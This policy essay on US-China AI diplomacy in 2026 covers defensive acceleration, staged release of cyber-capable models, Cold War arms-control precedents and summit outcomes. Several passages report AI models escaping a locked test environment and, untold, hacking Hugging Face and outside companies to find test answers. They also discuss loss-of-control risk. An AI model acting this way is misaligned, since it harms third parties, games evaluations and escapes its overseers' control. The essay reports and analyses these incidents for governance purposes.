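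In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks. Even if both governments later wanted a broader agreement, smuggling could prevent them from proving their good faith. Kokotajlo imagines China honestly telling the United States that it can't locate some of its own chips, and the United States concluding that they must be in a secret project. He thinks Washington should either enforce its export controls or repeal them, because for a deal it matters more that China knows where its chips are than that the United States does.

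## Building defenses first, or pausing to build them

Negotiating a limit on AI could take years, but a government can strengthen its own defenses in the meantime without anyone's consent. Some writers think good enough defenses would make a pause unnecessary, while others want to slow AI down because the defenses aren't ready. Both camps accept that AI makes some attacks easier to carry out, that defenders can get the best models first, and that this head start won't last.

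### Changing the balance instead of slowing down

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularized defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that people should speed up the technologies that make defense easier, without giving more power to central authorities. He warns that if attack is easy, somebody can pose as everyone's protector and stay in charge permanently.

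Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters have already cut transmission, and pocket air testers can detect the new virus a day after scientists sequence it. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak in two months. He opposes a general slowdown of technology because delay does great harm and because anyone who ignores the slowdown gains an advantage.

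In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class data center today may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, even with the advantage of a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium.

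Toner therefore wants governments to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a leading laboratory's first dangerous model and the day almost anyone can run one like it. In that time they could train power company staff, stockpile protective equipment and plan how to recover from a major cyberattack. Much of this work doesn't require AI. Short delays before developers publish model weights would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts of coming dangerous abilities. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

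Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has a more ambitious plan. He expects advanced AI to let governments build defenses on a scale impossible today. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes states deploy attack and defense on a similar scale.

Suppose it takes $3 of defense to stop $1 of attack, and two rivals have $100 billion each. If both spend half on attack, each needs $150 billion of defense and has only $50 billion. If they agree to spend $10 billion on attack and $90 billion on defense, each needs $30 billion of defense and has three times that. Attack is still cheaper than defense, but a cheater would have to more than triple its attack forces to overcome the other's defenses.

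Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* assigns payoffs to such a deal. Each side gets 95 if both choose defense. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, either could win. A government would therefore gain slightly by cheating, but light inspection could deter it. If it thought it had even odds of winning an open race, a 5% chance that its cheating would be caught and start that race would be enough. If it were 90% sure of winning, the chance of being caught would have to be 25%, and if it were more than 97.5% sure, it wouldn't want the deal.

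Military contractors would have less reason to oppose this plan than a halt, because they would build the defenses. But the plan depends on AI much more capable than today's, and Drexler accepts that states will keep competing in the near term. He wants them to prepare now and change course late, but before a crisis. Nobody knows how to recognize that moment, and by then one side may think it is about to win.

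### Slowing down so that defenses can catch up

In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that companies might have to pace AI development to leave "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". Axios reports that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, which led OpenAI to pause its training. By October OpenAI was calling the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give defenders an advantage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* treats helping defenders and slowing frontier AI development as parts of the same policy.

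Buterin accepts some of this. The criticism he found most compelling was that superintelligence might be only six years away, too soon for the defenses he wants. If liability laws weren't enough, he would make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. Each set of signatures would work for every chip or for none, making it hard to exempt one country's army. He calls this a stopgap, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer now.

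Toner is pessimistic about humanity's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. The two camps therefore disagree more about whether there is time to build defenses at the current pace of AI progress than about whether to build them.

### How long defenders would be exposed

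Suppose a leading laboratory builds a model that can break into power grids. Defenders with access to it need 18 months to protect the most important systems, but other developers match it in nine, so those systems are exposed for nine months. The 18 months is invented, but the time other developers take to catch up is the midpoint of a forecast from June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months.

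| What changes | Defenses ready | Followers have the model | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Month 18 | Month 9 | 9 months |
| **The leader alone stops training new models** | Month 18 | Month 9 | 9 months |
| **Defenders see the danger coming and start 3 months early** | Month 15 | Month 9 | 6 months |
| **More money and staff cut the work by a third** | Month 12 | Month 9 | 3 months |
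| **Every developer slows to half speed** | Month 18 | Month 18 | None |

A pause by the leader alone doesn't help here because the deadline depends on when the followers build the dangerous model. It could even do harm if the leader stops just before building that model. The followers might still build theirs by month nine, and defenders who needed such a model to find their weaknesses could start only then. The defenders would finish in month 27, after 18 months of exposure. However, the followers would take longer if they depended on copying the leader.

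The leader's pause does keep new dangers from piling up. If a new dangerous ability appeared every six months and each took 18 months to guard against, defenders would always be working on three at once.

Even a short delay can be valuable if it slows the followers. Suppose that defenders protect the same number of systems each month, and half are safe when the followers arrive in month nine. The total exposure is then equivalent to leaving every system open for 2.25 months. If the followers arrive three months later, it falls to one month, because the delay removes the period when the most systems would have been open to attack.

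Defenders also have to use the time well, which proved hard in the first months of Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that some asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked the records again when the project was almost five months old. According to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Anthropic had 26,153 findings but had passed fewer than 10% of them to maintainers. Its public ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard listed 421, which is still only 1.6% of the findings. Many of the others may not be urgent, because maintainers judged only about half of the flaws they reviewed to be serious,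 compared with more than 90% in the model's ratings.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The main shortage is of people to check and repair shared software, so a pause would achieve more if governments also paid for that work. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidized models, training and support for essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

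### Giving defenders the model first

Staged release means giving a dangerous model to selected defenders before the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) did this with Mythos Preview in April. The first users were 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

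OpenAI has similarly limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted defenders. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that this helps companies with large security budgets more than the independent programmers whose code they rely on. Those programmers must still deal with any flaws the new tools find.

In the exposure example, staged release lets defenders start in month zero while attackers wait. The head start lasts only while trusted users alone have access to the model. A group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview by guessing its web address through an outside vendor's system, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. The head start also ends when any developer releases a comparable model without safeguards.

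### Why excluded governments feel threatened

No government in the European Union had access to Mythos Preview when euro-area finance ministers prepared to discuss it that spring. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions". Meanwhile, the American NSA was using the model. The White House opposed a plan to give about 70 more organizations access, partly because it feared that this wouldn't leave enough computing power for the government.

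On June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency would soon get access to Mythos. Less than two weeks later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its frontier models, and the company suspended access for everyone, according to Fortune (2026). The US government could therefore end even a close ally's head start at any time.

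China had more reason to worry. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reported in August that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and resented being unable to use it even for ordinary purposes. Their fear is reasonable even if Anthropic's aims are defensive. An American spy agency was using the model, and Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". If Americans repaired their own systems while Chinese ones stayed vulnerable, the United States could attack more easily and would be less exposed to retaliation.

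Some of the benefits do reach China, since a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, but software made only for the Chinese market does not benefit. A fairly sympathetic Chinese commentary quoted in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* called the limited release the most conservative way to reveal the most dangerous model, and added that nobody yet knew whether Anthropic had judged correctly.

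### A catch-up period after each dangerous model

China Books Review's *Before parity*, written before the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, proposes a way to make staged release less threatening. When a new model crosses a defined capability threshold, both countries would observe a "defensive catch-up period". China would promise the same restraint if one of its models overtook America's. The United States could also offer selected Chinese companies tightly controlled access, with Anthropic's engineers using the model to test the companies' code.

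The proposal has a security motive as well as a diplomatic one. China has more reason to sabotage American AI the further behind it thinks it is, and sharing some of the protection might reduce that incentive. However, Chinese companies would have to show American engineers their code, and China's government might fear that the engineers would tell the NSA about any flaws they found. A jointly checked facility like the one proposed for inspecting data centers might be easier to accept.

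Governments would give up less under a catch-up period than under a pause if the period delayed only a model's release. But the leading country's intelligence agencies could then use the model during the months when everyone else was most exposed. A rival would be reassured only if the two governments also agreed not to attack with the model, which is much harder to check than a delayed release.

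The proposal doesn't say how long the period should last. A fixed length would be simple, but the repair figures suggest that defenders could easily fail to finish in time. Governments could instead stop training more capable models until operators had secured an agreed share of critical systems. That would turn the catch-up period into a short pause with a clear purpose and an end that both sides could work toward. It would also need a time limit, or a follower could prolong it by repairing its systems slowly.

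On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed its newest frontier model by six weeks to improve safeguards against hacking. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also urged federal pauses on AI training. A six-week delay may be enough to make one company's model safer, but it doesn't change when other developers will catch up.

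### When a shield makes an attack more likely

Attackers can use many defensive tools, such as those that search for software flaws. A defensive project can also become a target, since a thief who stole Anthropic's unreported findings of such flaws would have thousands of possible ways into other people's software.

A purely protective measure can still be dangerous. The Course Correct, a blog that criticizes "naive defensive acceleration", gives an example with imaginary countries. Countryland has to spend three times as much as its rival, Nationplace, when it attacks, and six times as much when it defends. Its disadvantage is smaller when it attacks, so it has a reason to strike first. Walls would remove that reason if they made Countryland's defense cost the same as Nationplace's attack.

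The walls also keep people from crossing the border. A third country, Stateground, has a contagious biological weapon that it never used because the disease might have spread back to its own people. With Countryland sealed off, Stateground can attack it at much less risk to itself, so the walls that made one war less likely have made another more likely. A defense can also make its owner bolder, as in the earlier cases of missile defense and a vaccine that only one country has.

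These objections generally apply much less to defenses that a government would not mind its rival having. Cleaner indoor air, software with few flaws and better encryption are usually in this group, because they are most useful to people who want to be left alone. A missile shield usually is not, since each side wants its own missiles to get through. Sharing the first kind of defense with rivals would make it less threatening, though a government might hesitate to repair networks that its spies rely on.

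### Does better defense reduce the demand for a pause?

If defenses work, leaders have less to fear from a race and may see no need for an agreement to pause. The same defenses can also make an agreement safer to keep, because a cheater could do less harm. Which effect is stronger depends on what the defenses protect against.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government expects a 20% chance that its rival will cheat successfully on a deal, and that inspections and lost benefits add 2 units to its expected losses. It signs only if it expects to lose less under the deal than in an open race.

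| New defenses | Loss if the rival cheats successfully | Expected cost of a deal | Cost of a race | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 35 | 9 | 8 | Race |
| **Protection from a rival's sudden attack** | 10 | 4 | 6 | Deal |
| **Protection from accidents and small groups** | 33 | 8.6 | 3 | Race |
| **Both** | 8 | 3.6 | 1 | Race |

Defenses against a sudden attack, such as secure military networks and missiles that would survive a first strike, make a deal more attractive because they mainly reduce the harm from trusting the wrong partner. DNA screening and vaccines mostly reduce the harm from a race, so they weaken the case for a deal. That isn't a reason to withhold them, because with both kinds of defense the harm from a race is 1, which is less than the harm from the deal in the second row. If defenses made a race that safe, governments would lose little by failing to agree.

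Leaders may overestimate their protection. If they expect to lose 1 unit in a race but would actually lose 10, they will pass up a deal in which they would lose 3.6. They are most likely to make this mistake about the risk of losing control of AI. Repaired software and vaccines would block some of the ways a hostile AI could do damage, but a government with excellent defenses against hackers and terrorists could still be unprepared for a system much more capable than its own experts.

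Defenses can also remove the warnings that make leaders act. Altman said the July breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", and he talked about slowing down soon afterward. If better security had stopped OpenAI's agents earlier, the public might never have heard about the attempt. Governments could preserve some of those warnings by requiring companies to publish reports of near misses, including attacks their defenses stopped.

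On balance, the effect on demand for a pause is a weak argument against building defenses. A pause may never happen or may break down, and repaired systems protect people either way. Governments that want a limit should prioritize defenses against cheating, because these help most to make a deal possible. They also have reason to start before negotiations begin, because a country that enters a pause with its systems already half repaired needs a shorter one and has less to lose if its rival withdraws.

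## What mutual vulnerability has led governments to do

Two governments that can badly hurt each other have a reason to agree to limit their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes did so during the Cold War, but the limits were usually much narrower than a halt to weapons development, and both sides kept building almost everything the agreements didn't cover.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

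In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. The Soviet Union had only about 3,000 nuclear warheads against America's 25,000, but each country could have killed millions of the other's people. During the crisis, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It restricted neither side and needed no inspectors. The two capitals still have such a line.

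That August they joined Britain in signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside its rival's borders. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, so banning them would have required inspections. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year and Khrushchev offered at most three, so the negotiators left underground tests out. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty has lasted, though France and China never signed it and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

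Fear of war was one motive, and fallout was another. Fallout had been drifting over every country, including those that ran the tests, and parents worried about radioactive strontium in milk. Deterrence couldn't prevent this harm because the tests caused it without anyone attacking.

The closest thing to a pause came earlier, in late 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing while they negotiated, with no treaty and no inspections. The halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing with little warning in September 1961. Within about two months it had carried out dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have started work while the halt was still in force.

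### Missile defenses and germ weapons

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 helped keep it that way by limiting each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and a later amendment cut this to one site. That was too few interceptors to stop a full-scale attack, so neither side had to add missiles just to get past the other's defenses.

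The two governments could check most of this by satellite, because interceptor sites and their large radars take years to build and are hard to hide. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty, and Moscow admitted the violation six years later. One radar couldn't protect Soviet cities, so Washington could argue about it for years without abandoning the treaty. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defenses against smaller missile powers.

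The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons. Both superpowers had developed them, and both could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Richard Nixon had ended the American program in 1969, partly because germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

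The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, who helped run the program, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

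Washington accepted a treaty it couldn't verify because it expected to lose little if Moscow cheated. That makes the convention a poor model for an AI agreement, in which one side's cheating might be decisive. The convention's history also shows that a government may secretly build a weapon that could harm everyone, including itself.

### Tanks in Europe

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had more thorough inspections than any of the other agreements. NATO counted about three Warsaw Pact tanks in Europe for each of its own and feared a surprise attack. The treaty limited both alliances to the same numbers of weapons, including 20,000 tanks and 20,000 artillery pieces each. Member governments exchanged detailed lists of their forces, and inspectors visited bases to check the lists. The members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

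Before the limits took effect, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains, where the treaty didn't apply. Governments might do the same with AI chips if they expected a limit. Russia stopped complying in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, launching the kind of large offensive the treaty was meant to make harder.

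| Agreement | Who could harm whom | What it limited | How the parties checked | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hotline, 1963** | Each superpower could devastate the other. | Nothing | No checks needed | Yes, with newer equipment |
| **Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963** | The same, and fallout harmed everyone. | Tests above ground | Instruments outside the tester's territory | Yes, but underground tests continued |
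| **ABM Treaty, 1972** | Each could retaliate after a first strike. | Missile defenses | Satellites | For 30 years |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | Each could spread disease or answer with nuclear weapons. | All biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it for years |
| **Conventional forces treaty, 1990** | Each alliance could invade, and the Warsaw Pact had more tanks. | Tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons | Shared data and visits to bases | Russia stopped complying after 17 years |

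### Arsenals grew anyway

The growth of nuclear arsenals is the strongest evidence against the claim that mutual vulnerability leads to restraint. The Soviet Union and the United States each built more warheads than they needed to destroy the other's cities. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 3,000 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986, and the American one peaked at about 31,000 in 1967.

One reason is that each side also aimed at the other's missiles. An agreement that accompanied the ABM Treaty froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying one silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left. With ten warheads per missile, it can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. Both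 countries added warheads to their missiles, which made silos on both sides less safe without exceeding the launcher limit. An AI agreement that limited the number of chips but not better algorithms would have a similar gap.

Vulnerability also can't explain the timing of the agreements. Each superpower could destroy the other throughout the 1970s and 1980s, yet the stockpiles grew for most of that period and fell sharply only around its end. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy, and the Soviet economy was in trouble. The agreements of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the treaty of 1990 came as the Cold War was ending. Vulnerability may be necessary for such agreements, but leaders also need a reason to act on it at a particular time.

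Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warn in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (苏 and 贾, 2025) that the nuclear analogy hides differences in how AI and nuclear technology work and do harm. Cold War thinking also leaves out every country except the two rivals. This matters for a pause because companies and third countries can develop AI in ways they could never develop nuclear weapons.

### Contact resumes after Mythos

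Before 2026, American and Chinese officials had held one formal dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Americans talked mostly about misuse, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and official contact then largely stalled. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed what Mythos Preview could do. Seventeen days later, a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing.

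Geopolitechs suggests that Mythos was a very important reason for the change. Its evidence is mainly the timing, but the American motives it describes are plausible. If the United States reviewed dangerous models before release and China didn't, Chinese developers would catch up while American ones waited. If only one country restricted access, criminals could get an equally capable model from the other. Estimates at the time put Chinese models only seven or eight months behind, so American officials were responding mainly to a danger they foresaw from China rather than one it already posed.

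Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May that their governments would hold an AI dialogue, according to the Chinese foreign ministry in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Four months later they had still signed nothing, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. According to an analysis from Fudan University, trade negotiators now coordinate the AI talks, which will probably make meetings more regular but also pull them toward disputes over export controls.

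### An accident, and a request for brakes

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the breakout described earlier, in which two of its models, without being told to, hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own that month. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that both companies paused training on new models and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards.

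A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause.

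On the first day the statement had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. But the signers disagreed among themselves, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

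The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects the main criticisms of the appeal. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies could "just stop". Others suspected established companies of trying to keep out competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, whose chief scientist had signed the appeal, complained that rival laboratories talked too much about doom. A few weeks later, Krasodomski (2026) took a middle position in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urging readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it entrench American laboratories or worsen the rivalry with Beijing.

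The training pauses in July supported Sinofsky's point by showing that a company can stop when it is frightened enough. But they were short, and each company could expect to resume before its rivals had gained much. A longer halt would have hurt a company far more, which is why the signers wanted rules that bound everyone. In early September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the laboratories to negotiate such rules themselves, with outside verification, because governments were moving too slowly.

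### How Washington answered

Trump had already told reporters in July that America had to "dominate the future". Greminger (2026), who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quotes the remark in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* as a worrying example of treating AI as a race that only one side can win. Greminger argues that rivals can cooperate without trust if they see the same threat, as they have on the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation.

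On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause" and said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

If the only objection is that China won't pause, a credible Chinese offer could change the American answer, which is the Center for American Progress's hopeful reading. If the objection is that falling behind would be worse than anything else, an offer might not be enough. In the earlier example where attack can only spread harm, a government that would lose 9 by pausing alone needed to be at least one-third confident that its rival would pause too. If it thought it would lose 29, it would need to be about 91% confident. Leaders who talk about falling behind as Bessent did are likely to demand extremely good verification.

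The administration was much more willing to control who could use a model. The June order took Anthropic's models off the market, and the administration also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress calls this a secret licensing system in all but name. These controls could slow the release of American models, but they didn't stop companies from training better ones, and they exempted Chinese open-weight models.

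### From the September channel to the November guardrails

In late August China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that observers read as Beijing's conditions for talks. The two sides should distinguish security threats from technological competition, and Washington should prove that any rules also applied to American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States had mostly met the second condition, because it restricted American models more than Chinese ones. But CCTV had called for public rules and outside audits, which a secret system does not provide.

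At a meeting in New York in September, Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. After Xi visited Washington later that month, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for SI incidents, using the White House's new name for AI. In its own account, the Chinese government said that AI "must be kept under human control". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

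Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the channel to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which aimed to make accidental escalation less likely. In this respect it resembles the 1963 hotline more than the test ban. Lonergan explains that the channel isn't arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI development and has no means of verification or enforcement.

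Before the Trump-Xi summit, the Center for American Progress recommended five outcomes. The governments adopted something close to two of them, a line for urgent warnings and continuing talks. They didn't define a genuine security threat publicly, promise to share research on controlling AI, or issue a joint statement about slowing down. When asked about regulating advanced AI, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

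The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they also discussed superintelligence, without settling on a definition. Washington had tightened limits on chip exports just before the meeting. The same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

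In the most specific result, the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said on November 20 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 principle on launching nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An army could meet the standard by having one officer approve a list of a thousand targets, or by having a person approve each shot.

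### How Beijing sees the danger, and the proposals

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the problems of governing AI globally. The essay warns that the most capable models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival, and that no country can handle such risks alone.

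Chinese concern about AI predates that essay. In January, *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about an international statement calling for a delay in developing superintelligence, and he named failed alignment and loss of control as the central risks (彭 and 曾, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). After the Hugging Face incident, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website called loss of control a real risk and compared the models to a student who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers (钟言, 2026, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*). *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's latest AI safety framework also warns that AI development may accelerate itself.

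None of these official texts calls for China to slow down. The July commentary says the answer is certainly not to stop developing AI, and it blames the incident partly on America's market-led approach. The November essay says repeated export controls by "individual countries" have destroyed trust, which has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gathers official statements of concern as grounds for hope. The statements show that Chinese officials can discuss the danger openly, but a government that fears losing control of AI may still think its rival should be the one to stop.

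The Center for American Progress suggests why Beijing might think so. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. But Chinese leaders probably believe they can control their own companies, and worry more about an American laboratory releasing a dangerous model under commercial pressure. That would give them a strong interest in American restraint and a weaker one in their own.

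Many Chinese analysts also distrust the timing of American proposals. Geopolitechs describes a common view that Washington seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and uses pressure when the lead is large. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators read the American request for talks as a sign that Washington feared China was winning. The November chip restrictions fit this suspicion. For Washington, the restrictions protect a lead it might need if talks fail, so each government can believe it is being prudent while the other is acting in bad faith.

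Inspection is another obstacle. Some Chinese experts worry that American testers with access to a model's weights and training data would collect intelligence, and these experts would probably reject such access. Without it, promises would be hard to verify. Chinese analysts also doubt that an American commitment would survive Congress or the next election. China wants to include developing countries through the United Nations, and a deal between the two powers alone could damage its position as their representative.

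Beijing prefers to start with easier subjects. A follow-up to the *Qiushi* essay, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), recommends cooperating first on climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust from there. It opposes imposing one country's regulatory system on everyone. This gradual approach resembles Jervis's advice to break a large bargain into small ones, but Jervis wanted each step to test whether the other side would keep its word when it could gain by cheating. Neither country gains much by cheating on flood warnings, so success there would be weak evidence of whether either would honor a limit on frontier AI.

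### What the two governments have adopted

By early December 2026, the responses ranged from new ways to communicate, which both governments accepted, to a pause, which neither had proposed.

| Kind of response | What happened in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Communication** | An AI dialogue, a channel for incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications | Agreed by both governments |
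| **Limits on use** | Human involvement in military decisions | Announced by Bessent, with no published terms |
| **Limits on access** | American restrictions on the release of some models, and staged release by companies | Adopted in the United States, but not jointly |
| **Slowdown** | Appeals from company leaders, employees and state legislators | No agreement, and Trump opposes it |
| **Pause** | Short halts in training at OpenAI and Anthropic after the July incidents | Temporary and voluntary |

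The leading country can accept communication and limits on use without giving up its lead. The American limits on access cost companies some sales but left the government free to use the models. A slowdown, which the agreements do not include, would be the first measure on the list to require either government to give up future capability.

### Attack, accident or loss of control

Events in the spring and summer give rough evidence of which dangers lead governments to act. Mythos mainly demonstrated offensive capability, since Anthropic hadn't publicly lost control of a model. It led the American government to take part in decisions about model releases, and it preceded the renewed contact with China. In late August, Bessent's agenda for the talks still centered on keeping powerful models away from groups such as terrorists and criminals. Fear of attack therefore seems to have led mostly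 to limits on access to models.

The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to stop some of its training, which Mythos had not led any company to do. But it cannot have caused the decision to hold talks in September, because the presidents had agreed on a dialogue in May, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported the plan the same day OpenAI disclosed the break-in. At most, the accident influenced what the two sides discussed. A channel for reporting incidents is a natural response to accidents. For example, the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to an international convention on reporting nuclear accidents within five months.

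Nobody can completely separate the two causes. OpenAI's models could cause a serious accident only because they were good at hacking, and a channel for reporting accidents would also be useful during a deliberate attack. The American government also had other reasons to talk to China, including trade and the shrinking lead of American models over Chinese ones.

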